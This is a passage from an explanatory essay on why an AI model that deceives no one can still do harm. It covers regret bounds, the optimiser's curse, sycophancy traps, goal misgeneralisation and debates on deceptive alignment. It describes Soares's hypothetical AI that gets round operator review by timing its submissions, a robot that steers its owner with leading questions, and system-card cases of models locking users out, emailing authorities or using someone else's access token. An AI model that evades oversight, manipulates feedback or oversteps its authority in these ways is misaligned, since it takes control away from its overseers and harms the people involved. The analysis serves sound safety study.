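Outer training sets a model's candidates, starting beliefs and method of comparison, so a poor choice at run time may come from too little information in the input or from weights that use that information badly. Theories of in-context learning have begun to separate these two causes. *In-Context Operator Learning on the Space of Probability Measures* (2026) studies models that learn from samples in the prompt how to transform one probability distribution into another. Its error bound splits the estimation error into two terms, one that shrinks as the number of training tasks grows and one that shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Quadrupling the number of training tasks halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

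*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares a transformer with the best possible predictor given the same examples. The best predictor's error, which the paper calls the Bayes risk, falls as examples accumulate, but the transformer's additional error may not. If the Bayes risk falls from 1 to 0.05 while the additional error stays at 0.1, the additional error's share of the total rises from 9% to 67%. The paper uses this split to explain why in-context learning becomes less efficient in long contexts. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives an upper bound on the additional error for one type of transformer. The bound falls as the model gets larger and as training includes more prompts, provided that the amount of training grows along with the model.

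Good training can keep a model from being misled by a small sample. Suppose the pharmacy model's weights carry a starting belief equivalent to having seen 500 earlier cases, one of which had an interaction. After 100 clean records, it estimates the chance of an interaction at 1/600, so skipping the check has an expected loss of about 1.67 and the model keeps checking. It would need more than 500 clean records before it stopped checking. If real interactions were much rarer, the same starting belief would make it keep checking for too long.

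### When accurate beliefs limit the loss

A simple guarantee applies to a model with accurate beliefs about every policy it might choose. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π under the objective and V̂(π) the value that the model believes it has. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest believed value. If the two values differ by at most ε for every policy, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε

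The first step holds because the model overestimates π̂ by at most ε. The second holds because no policy has a higher believed value than π̂, and the third because the model underestimates π* by at most ε. The regret is therefore at most 2ε. If the search returns a policy whose believed value is δ below the highest, the regret is at most 2ε + δ.

No smaller limit would hold in general. With ε = 1, a policy worth 10 and a policy worth 8 could both have a believed value of 9, and a model that chose the worse one would lose 2.

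*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to outer training. It shows that a trained model's risk is at most that of a comparison model plus twice the largest gap between empirical and true risk across the class of models. Vapnik's condition for empirical risk minimisation to work is that this gap shrinks towards zero.

The proof only needs the model's estimates to be accurate for two policies, the best one and the chosen one. But nobody knows in advance which policy the model will choose, and it is more likely to choose one that it badly overestimates, so the guarantee has to cover every policy. The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. After 100 clean records, the pharmacy model estimates the loss from skipping as 0 when it is really 2, so ε is 2 and the limit on the regret is 4, while the actual regret is 1.

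### Small average errors and large regret

Developers usually know only a model's average error on some set of data. Consider an agent that handles customer complaints using a learned estimate of the reward for each action. The true reward is 1 for resolving a complaint and −5 for closing it unread. In the data the agent learned from, staff resolved 999 of every 1,000 complaints and closed one unread. Its estimate is exactly right for resolving a complaint, but its estimate for closing one unread is 5, which is 10 too high. Its average error on that data is therefore 10/1,000 = 0.01. Because 5 is more than 1, the agent closes every complaint unread and gets 6 less per complaint than it would by resolving it, a loss 600 times the average error.

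Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has low expected error on its data but optimising it produces a policy with high regret. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the change in distribution when a policy starts to maximise the learned reward. They prove that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret, and penalties for departing from a reference policy do not remove the problem in general.

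The size of the problem depends on how well the data cover what a policy might do. If no combination of situation and action occurs more than K times as often under any policy as it does in the data, then the error in a policy's believed value is at most K times the average error. By the earlier proof, the regret is at most 2K times the average error. For the complaints agent, K is 1,000, so the regret is at most 20. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00005.

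A large error can also be harmless, or even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses outer training by policy gradient, which raises the probability of outputs with above-average reward. In the simplest case, the push on an output's score is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For example, a wrong answer, a mediocre one and an excellent one might have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 and starting probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, giving an average reward of 0.19. The push on the mediocre answer is then 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123, and the push on the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and may stay there for a long time. If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

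Shang and colleagues proved their results for simplified policies with a single input. They also tested measures of reward accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training on human preferences better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

They show that a wrong reward for a very improbable output has a negligible effect on policy gradient training, because the output's low probability scales down its influence. This result does not carry over to a model that searches by comparing all its candidates and taking the one with the highest score, because how improbable a candidate was beforehand does not affect the comparison.

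### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and pointed out that the selection causes it.

The pharmacy model is an example. Over many samples of 100 records, the recorded cost of skipping averages 2, its true cost, and the cost of checking is always 1. But the model skips when its records contain no interaction, which happens in 82% of samples, and checks otherwise. The estimated cost of the option it chooses therefore averages 0.82 × 0 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.18, about a tenth of the true average, 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 = 1.82.

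*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the effect for empirical risk minimisation from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected value of a minimum is never greater than the minimum of the expected values. In this example, these values are 0.18 and 1 respectively. The paper also relates the effect to overfitting, in which a rule does better on its training cases than on new ones.

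Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values are Δ apart, using estimates whose errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Disappointment is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. They later found a mistake in the simulation and revised the results in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

| Gap between true values (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
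|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure.

Disappointment can occur without regret. In the first row, the options are equally good, so regret is zero, but the chosen option still falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Disappointment grows with the number of options. With equal true values and the same errors, it is about 1.5 for ten options and 2.5 for a hundred, so a model that searches more widely should discount its highest estimate more.

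Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, moving less reliable estimates further. Suppose values typically lie around 0 with a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 becomes 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, so the option with the lower original estimate is the better choice. If all the options had the same starting expectation and equally reliable estimates, the correction would reduce the disappointment without changing the choice.

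The severity of the effect depends on how often very large errors occur. Maier and colleagues draw on recent theorems about what happens as selection for a high measured score gets stronger. Stronger selection keeps helping if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores consist mostly of error, and stronger selection can lower the true value. The theorems cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues apply them mainly to scores that differ from what developers want, but note that the same reasoning holds for the gap between the empirical and true versions of one objective.

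People who evaluate policies often overlook the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over a decade. All but two estimated the benefit of a learned policy with a model fitted to data, which tends to exaggerate it. None of the usual justifications for this method ruled out large false benefits, either in theory or in a simulation of matching refugees to places. The same problem arises inside a model that uses the same beliefs to choose a policy and to predict its success. A confident prediction is then weak evidence that the choice was good, because the errors that led to the choice also raise the prediction.

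### Beliefs that experience does not correct

In all the examples so far, enough of the right data would remove the error. But a model may also be unable to represent the truth, and its own actions may determine which data it gets. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study this combination in *Epistemic Traps* using Berk-Nash rationalisability, a concept from the economists Esponda and Pouzo.

An agent follows some mix of actions and observes the consequences. Its beliefs settle on whichever of its possible world models best fits those observations, even if none fits well. It then takes the action that is best according to those beliefs. For a set of actions A, let Γ(A) be all the actions that the agent could end up choosing in this way after following some mix of the actions in A. The set is self-justifying if

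A ⊆ Γ(A)

so that every action in it is a best response to beliefs that the set itself could produce. An action is rationalisable if it belongs to some self-justifying set. If it forms such a set alone, it is an equilibrium, because taking it produces the evidence that supports taking it again.

Xu and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users who are wrong. The agent in their model wants approval and can either agree or correct the user. Approval follows agreement with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The agent's world model contains only one number, θ. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both. If the agent agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

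θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

and the agent prefers to agree if θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose that p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.9, so correcting is the better policy. An agent that always agrees observes 60% approval and sets θ* to 0.6. It concludes that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing, with a regret of 0.3 per case. An agent that always corrects sets θ* to 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both policies are equilibria, and which one the agent reaches depends on whether it starts by agreeing in more or less than 80% of cases.

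If users dislike both responses, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose p_S is 0.2 and p_H is 0.4. If the agent always agrees, it comes to believe that correcting would win 80% approval, and if it always corrects, it comes to believe that agreeing would win 60%, so in either case it would prefer to switch. Correcting is the only rationalisable action when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. An agent that could represent the two probabilities separately, and knew them, would correct users whenever p_H was greater than p_S.

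Wrong world models explain only some sycophancy, though Xu and colleagues present them as the cause of sycophancy in general. If p_S is greater than p_H, agreeing really is the best way to win approval, so the policy serves its objective well and the fault is in the objective.

Their theory is also better at ruling out behaviours than at predicting which will occur. A theorem by Esponda and Pouzo implies that any action an agent keeps returning to in the long run is rationalisable, but a rationalisable action may never occur. The theorem assumes that the agent learns by Bayesian updating, that its actions become optimal given its beliefs, and that its beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting world models. The examples have only two actions and beliefs with a single parameter, and it isn't known whether a language model's beliefs about users have anything like this form.

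Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model repeatedly chose whether to agree with a false statement and received a score of 0 or 1. The prompt included its last ten choices and scores. As predicted, the models mostly corrected the user when p_H was high and p_S low, differed widely between runs when both were high, and switched most often when both were low. But a model that simply repeated a choice after scoring 1 and changed it after scoring 0 would also switch often when both probabilities were low, and would keep the same choice for long stretches when both were high. The results therefore fit the theory but don't show that the models hold the beliefs it assumes.

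A second experiment offered a choice between reporting a security weakness, which always earned 10 points, and exploiting it, which earned 100 points if undetected and −100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of detection is below 45%. Models given an "overconfident" prompt exploited the weakness almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. With a true detection rate of 80%, exploiting has an expected score of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60 points, a regret of 70. Models given a "pessimistic" prompt almost always reported the weakness, even when detection was impossible. Xu and colleagues count this as robust safety, but under the objective of scoring points, reporting when detection is impossible has a regret of 90.

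The beliefs in this experiment came from the prompt, which described the overconfident model as putting the risk of being caught below 10% and rarely updating this belief, even after failures. The experiment therefore shows that language models can act consistently on a fixed false belief when a prompt gives them one. It provides little evidence that they form such beliefs on their own, or that experience would fail to correct the ones they form.

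### Changes between training and use

A policy can also fall short because the world has changed since the model learned about it. If dangerous interactions used to occur in one case in 2,000, skipping the check had an expected loss of 0.5 and was the right choice. If a popular new medicine raises the rate to one in 500, skipping becomes the wrong choice, but adding more records from before the change will only strengthen the evidence for it.

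A model can also rely on features that stop being informative. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and may fail when an insect appears elsewhere. They argue that this error is more serious than a lack of computing power, because a finite sample changes the objective that training minimises. Many more rules fit the training data than perform well on the true distribution.

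When a model learns from its input, the examples in the prompt may differ from the case that follows them, or the tasks in use may differ from those in training. The second problem could affect the transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on noisy regression problems, which shrank their coefficients to suit the noise in training. Suppose a network has learned to halve its slopes and is then given a task with no noise, such as the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). It would predict 3 for an input of 3, when the correct answer is 6.

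### Actions that change the data

Sometimes the model itself causes the change, which machine learning researchers call performativity. The usual example, which Maier and colleagues also give, is a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users like.

A navigation app can aim to minimise the average journey time and still follow a bad policy. Imagine that drivers can choose between a road, which takes 20 minutes, and a bridge, which takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The app's records come from a time when 20% of drivers used the bridge and it took 14 minutes, so the app sends everybody over the bridge, which then takes 30 minutes. When the app learns from the new records, it sends everybody by road. The bridge then takes 10 minutes, so the next update sends everybody back over it.

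The app could adjust its advice more gradually and settle at x = 0.5, where both routes take 20 minutes and the records give no reason to change the advice. But a better policy would send only a quarter of drivers over the bridge. The bridge would then take 15 minutes, and the average journey would take 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 20 = 18.75 minutes. The app does not find this policy because it treats the recorded times as fixed and leaves out the delay that each additional driver causes for everyone else on the bridge. Maier and colleagues leave performativity out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary, but they expect such feedback to intensify as AI systems become more influential.

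An agent may also influence what it learns about its own objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Suppose a robot is meant to do whichever job its owner prefers, and learns the preference by asking. Its reward is 10 for cleaning the floors if the owner chooses that, or 4 for tending the garden if the owner chooses that instead. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so the robot expects a reward of 7. A leading question always gets the answer "floors" but reduces the reward by 1 because it wastes time, so the robot expects 9 and asks the leading question.

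Cleaning the floors without asking would be worth 1 more than this, whether the owner really preferred the floors or the garden. The robot still prefers to ask, because the answer determines which reward function it will count as correct. Armstrong and colleagues show that agents of this kind may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse under every reward function they consider possible. Their strongest condition for avoiding this, uninfluenceability, requires the agent to learn its reward function only by learning facts about its environment. The robot's leading question violates this condition because it produces the owner's answer instead of revealing an existing preference.

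## How a model that deceives no one can still do harm

A robot can ask its owner a leading question without trying to mislead anyone. It asks because asking raises its expected reward, and if it could explain its choices, it might give that reason. Much of the worry about AI concerns models that hide their objectives. To judge whether a model that hides nothing is therefore safe, we need to know what counts as deception, and researchers use the word for several different things.

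### Senses of deception

The strongest sense of deception is deceptive alignment, in which a model whose objective differs from the training objective behaves well in training in order to keep its own objective and act on it later. Hubinger and colleagues proposed three conditions for it. The model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights. The model must represent the fact that training selects it for some objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also predict that the threat of modification will eventually end.

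The paper's example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There will be five runs, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training gives it the objective of reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and to B from then on, it reaches B three times. A robot that knew all this would therefore go to A until training ended. A robot whose objective covered only the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

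In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger distinguishes deceptive alignment from dishonesty, in which a model knows one thing and outputs another. For example, a language model that has seen programmers make the same mistake many times may repeat it even though, in some sense, it could write correct code. He borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra about a child who inherits a company and must choose someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want the child's approval; and schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes. Sycophants may tell the child many falsehoods, but only schemers behave well now in order to do something else later.

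Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. This excludes a compulsive liar who tells many people unrelated lies, and a language model that flatters users only because its training data contained flattery. A model that tries to mislead its developers counts even if they can see through it. Apollo Research calls a model deceptively aligned if it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. This definition is broader than that of Hubinger and colleagues because it covers deception of whoever monitors or retrains a model after its release.

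In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski says he sometimes uses "deceptive" even more loosely, to describe a system that knows more than its outputs reveal. The language model GPT-3, for instance, tends to continue a badly spelled prompt with more bad spelling, although it can spell. Demski attributes this to its training objective, which was to imitate people rather than to be useful to them. He also mentions the treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned until its behaviour changes at an opportune moment. He notes that, as a practical definition, this is the same as generalising values poorly.

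In this section, a non-deceptive model is one that has no plan to mislead its developers or users. If every harmful change of behaviour counted as deception, a non-deceptive model would be safe from such changes by definition. The narrower meaning rules out deceptive alignment and strategic deception aimed at developers or users, but the model may still be wrong, leave things out, or behave differently in new situations.

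A model that does not deceive its developers may still lie to other people. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes a hypothetical case in which developers reward an AI whenever the balance of a bank account goes up. The AI starts sending emails that trick people into wiring money to the account. It lies deliberately in these emails, but it need not know that it is in training, and it may have no reason to hide the emails from its developers.

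### From honesty to safety

A model does harm through its outputs and actions, which depend on its policy and its circumstances. Its policy depends on its objective, its beliefs and the search that connects them. Any of these can be faulty even if the model has no plan to mislead anyone, so a model without such a plan can still do harm.

The premise about policy is the least controversial of these. It also implies that a deceptively aligned model may always behave well if its developers would certainly catch it misbehaving, as Apollo Research points out, adding that this arrangement could be fragile. The premise about objectives, beliefs and search doesn't fit every network, since some may have no separate objective. But a network without one can also have a harmful policy, and it is less able to plan to mislead anyone, so it can still do harm without deceiving anyone.

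The remaining premise is plausible because a model that plans to mislead somebody has to represent what that person believes and favour actions that make the belief false. Neither a small sample nor a wrong objective automatically leads a model to do this.

This argument shows that an honest model can do harm, but not how often one will. Honesty is still useful, because developers can ask an honest model what it plans to do and correct it if they dislike the answer. This works only if someone asks in time and the model knows what makes its plan dangerous.

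### The right objective with the wrong beliefs

The pharmacy model that skipped its checks after 100 clean records had exactly the objective its developers intended. If one in every 500 prescriptions involved a dangerous interaction, the model would let about 20 through in 10,000. If a pharmacist asked why it had stopped checking, it could truthfully answer that checks take time and that its records contained no dangerous interactions.

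The 100 clean records are weak evidence, though the pharmacist might find them reassuring. Even if the true rate were 3%, there would be a 5% chance of getting 100 clean records, and at that rate skipping the check would have an expected loss of 30 per case. A good statistician would add this warning, but even an honest model cannot add it if it underestimates its own uncertainty.

A faulty search can do similar damage. Suppose a model checks every pair of medicines on a prescription but never checks three together. It reports each result correctly but misses an interaction that occurs only when a patient takes all three.

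Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that failures of capability carry only the risk of accidents due to incompetence. "Only" may understate the risk when a system handles prescriptions or runs a power station, where one accident can be very serious. But their contrast with models that competently pursue the wrong goal is sound. The pharmacy model does not work towards dangerous drug interactions, and once it has better records, its own objective favours resuming the checks.

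### The right beliefs and an acceptable disaster

Suppose one prescription in 2,000 involves a dangerous drug interaction and the model knows this rate exactly. Skipping the interaction check is then correct by the model's criterion, because its expected loss is 0.5, compared with 1 for checking. Over 10,000 prescriptions, skipping the check reduces the average total loss from 10,000 to 5,000. That 5,000 comes from about five patients who receive a dangerous combination of medicines, and the chance of at least one such case is over 99%.

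The model's regret is zero, and it has not misled anyone. Whether its objective is at fault depends on what people would accept. By setting the loss of a disaster at 1,000 and the loss of a check at 1, the developers ranked one disaster as better than 1,001 checks. If they would reject that trade on reflection, they set the loss of a disaster too low, and a figure above 2,000 would have made the model check. If they would accept it, they have agreed to tolerate the five cases, as societies tolerate some harm when they set speed limits.

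Testing may not reveal the problem. About 61% of 1,000-prescription trials would contain no dangerous interaction, and in those trials the model would look both fast and safe.

Expected loss also doesn't depend on whether disasters happen together. Suppose there is a one in 2,000 chance that the drug database is corrupted, which would make all 10,000 prescriptions dangerous unless the model checked them. Skipping the check still has an expected loss of 0.5 per prescription and still causes five disasters on average, but there is now a 99.95% chance of no disasters and a 0.05% chance of 10,000. A model that minimises expected loss ranks this equal to the earlier situation, though many people would find it much worse. Minimising the largest possible regret in a single case, by contrast, would require the check, because skipping can turn out 999 worse than checking, while checking can turn out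 only 1 worse than skipping.

### The wrong objective, openly pursued

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agents had to learn general skills, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

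The reward function was correct because it rewarded only reaching the coin. But in every training level, going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, just as lamplight and button presses earned the same reward for the robot in the lamp room.

A rerun of the experiment produced a score that could easily be mistaken for partial success. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character that runs to the right bumps into many coins on the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

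When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often, and more randomisation helped further. So the agents could learn the intended goal, but the original levels didn't require it.

In other experiments, the agents learned other substitutes:

- A mouse that always found cheese in the top right corner of its maze in training went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
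- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it could not use.

In the yellow gem example, the training reward did not favour shape over colour, so whether the model learned "the wrong goal" depends on what the developers meant.

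A further test complicates the claim that the CoinRun agent's internal objective was to go right. The agent had two parts: an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's predictions were highest next to the end wall, and in 950 images a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, away from the place the critic rated highest. Training with a reward for the coin had thus produced a critic that gave its highest ratings near the wall and an actor that went right. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

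One formal test of whether a policy is goal-directed compares how probable the observed behaviour is if the policy pursues some reward function with how probable it is if the policy is a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, while one that got lost after starting from a new square had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

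*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. It defines goal misgeneralisation as cases where a model's behaviour in a new situation fits some goal other than the intended one, but the model is still capable of achieving the intended goal there, meaning that a little tuning would bring the ability out. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

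In the main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, an expert bot visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though its input included the rewards it was receiving. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which lowered its score only a little. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns a reward of 0 or 1 in this environment, so the agent did more damage when its skills still worked after the change.

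The agent itself can cause the change. In one simulated world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave more trees standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it drove them extinct.

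In a milder case, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked the user what 6 was. A possible and more harmful case is InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting after training meant to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But its trainers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the fault may lie in the training objective.

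These experiments are several years old and use small agents or superseded language models. They show that a correct reward does not guarantee that a model learns the intended goal, and researchers still use them to make this point. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun. The experiments provide little evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause problems when they change.

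None of these agents hid anything. Anyone watching the CoinRun agent could see it run past the coin. Such a policy could still do harm if it were deployed where nobody was watching, or where one mistake could be serious.

### Misleading acts without an aim to mislead

A wrong objective can also give a model a reason to mislead people when it had none before. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Because she always met friends in restaurants, it acquired the goal of booking restaurants rather than meeting her wishes. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The assistant no longer counts as non-deceptive, but nothing in its training looked like deception, and it had no reason to deceive Alice until her preferences changed.

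One response is to train models not to deceive. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that this is harder than it sounds. He imagines an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Training has given it a mechanism that blocks any thought resembling deception. The AI notices that longer lists of instructions lead to longer delays. The delays occur because the operators are reviewing its instructions, but the mechanism blocks that explanation because thinking about operator review is a first step towards evading it.

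The AI also falsely believes that a very long list has a more than 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. It inferred this from the delays it remembers, but its developers had left out of its training the cases in which operators rejected its instructions, so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. It therefore treats the delay as a serious problem and uses a method that has worked on many others. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, solves it there, and translates the answer back. In the network, the operators are points, and numbers on the connections represent how carefully each operator checks. The solution is to send the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen much shorter requests. The mechanism that blocks deceptive thoughts does not react, because it has never had to work on abstract networks.

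Every step in this process is useful elsewhere and none is meant to give anyone a false belief, yet the result is a way around the operators' review. Soares concludes that the advantage of deceiving the operators is a fact about the world, not a property of particular thoughts, so a system that is good at finding advantages will tend to find this one too. *Truth and Advantage*, a related post, makes the same claim by analogy with truths, which are also hard to keep from a capable reasoner, but acknowledges that it offers little defence of the analogy.

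Soares calls his story unlikely and overly specific, and it is an illustration rather than evidence. It also depends on a filter that recognises deception only by its usual appearance. A filter that checked effects, such as whether a plan makes review less likely, might catch the weekday trick. Soares would probably reply that such a filter has to understand plans as well as the planner does. He thinks developers could either build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, or understand its thinking well enough to ensure that it never works out that deception would serve its goals. He thinks the second option takes much more mastery than penalising visibly deceptive behaviour.

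In the story, accurate beliefs would have removed the immediate motive, since an AI that knew rejection was harmless could have sent the list. But avoiding review would still have been an advantage in other cases.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

More recent evidence comes from AI agents that can use computers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes scenarios in which the model had command-line access, instructions to take initiative, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user. The model frequently locked the user out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A model could then openly pursue a reasonable objective and still ruin an innocent person's business.

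Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a more ordinary case. A user asked the model to submit a change to a code repository without giving it the necessary login. The model found an access token that it knew belonged to somebody else and used it. This served the task and required no plan to mislead the user, but using another person's credentials was not the model's decision to make.

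### Would a goal-directed part know about the world?

Some researchers doubt that goal-directed processes inside a model would pose much danger. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter consider systems that learn to predict what a person would do, as language models do in the first stage of their training. A common fear is that accurate prediction requires a goal-directed subroutine, for example to decide what to pay attention to, and that this subroutine might seize control of the world to predict better.

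They reply that the subroutine needs a model of the effects of its choices, and that two such models fit everything it has experienced. In the simpler one, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction, while in the other they affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. The subroutine may know a great deal about Earth, since it helps to predict people. But it has never observed its choices affecting Earth before the computation finished, so it has no reason to add that connection.

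Cohen and Hutter argue that connecting the subroutine to a model of Earth always adds complexity, even though an accurate model already includes the computer and therefore the subroutine's effects. Such a model includes only the choices that the subroutine actually makes. To compare options, the subroutine also has to work out what would follow from choices it will not make, and the physics of Earth doesn't specify how to insert those.

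Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to deceptive alignment. A deceptive imitator would need one part that predicts what a person would do and another that determines whether to output that prediction. During training, the second part always allows the output. A constant could do the same, so gradient descent should tend to replace the second part with something that improves the predictions. Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, and they note that the 2019 paper's examples of deceptive alignment concern reinforcement learning, not imitation.

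Cohen and Hutter's case is fairly strong for pure imitators, but most current AI agents are not pure imitators. Developers then train them with rewards, and the agents see the results of their actions. A coding agent that edits a file and then reads it has observed an effect outside the computation that produced the edit, so the simpler model no longer explains its experience. Cohen and Hutter themselves say they worry about other types of AI.

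Their conclusion also covers only human extinction, so it doesn't rule out a great deal of lesser harm. If pharmacy staff skip the check, a model that imitates them perfectly skips it too, and the same five disasters occur in 10,000 cases. The model can do this without a goal-directed subroutine or any information about the outside world beyond the prescription.

### If deceptive alignment is unlikely

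In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that the properties a model needs for deceptive alignment would probably arise in the wrong order. It must be goal-directed, have long-term goals, and understand both its own situation and the goal its developers are training it towards. Wheaton expects a language model to understand that training goal early, from learning to predict text in pre-training. Long-term goals are much harder to train, so they should come later, if at all. By then, training can attach the model's developing motivation to a goal it already understands, leaving no misaligned long-term goal for it to protect.

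Hubinger disagrees, and in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he calls deceptive alignment the default outcome of machine learning. He assumes that future training will be demanding enough to make every successful model understand what its developers want. Deceptive and well-meaning models would then behave identically in training, so which of them emerged would depend on gradient descent's biases. He admits that researchers understand these biases poorly, and he works through two scenarios, one in which the order of development matters a great deal and one in which training reaches much the same simple solution by any route. Wheaton's argument fits the first scenario. If the order of development hardly matters, showing that understanding comes early does little to settle which kind of model emerges.

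Even if Wheaton is right, models can still do harm in other ways. The CoinRun agent failed without long-term plans or any representation of being in training. The pharmacy model needs only a list of records to do harm. Wheaton's argument is also limited to models that cooperate in training in order to escape oversight later. It does not cover models that become manipulative because flawed training data reward manipulation.

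Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models are deceptively aligned and all of these do serious harm, while 5% of the others do serious harm through honest mistakes or wrong goals. Then 1% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95% of models do serious harm, and about five-sixths of those are not deceptively aligned. A low probability of deceptive alignment is therefore a poor reason to call a model safe. Deception may still deserve more than a sixth of the attention, because a model that hides its intentions can wait until it is able to do the most damage, and is harder to stop.

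### Does greater capability cure the faults?

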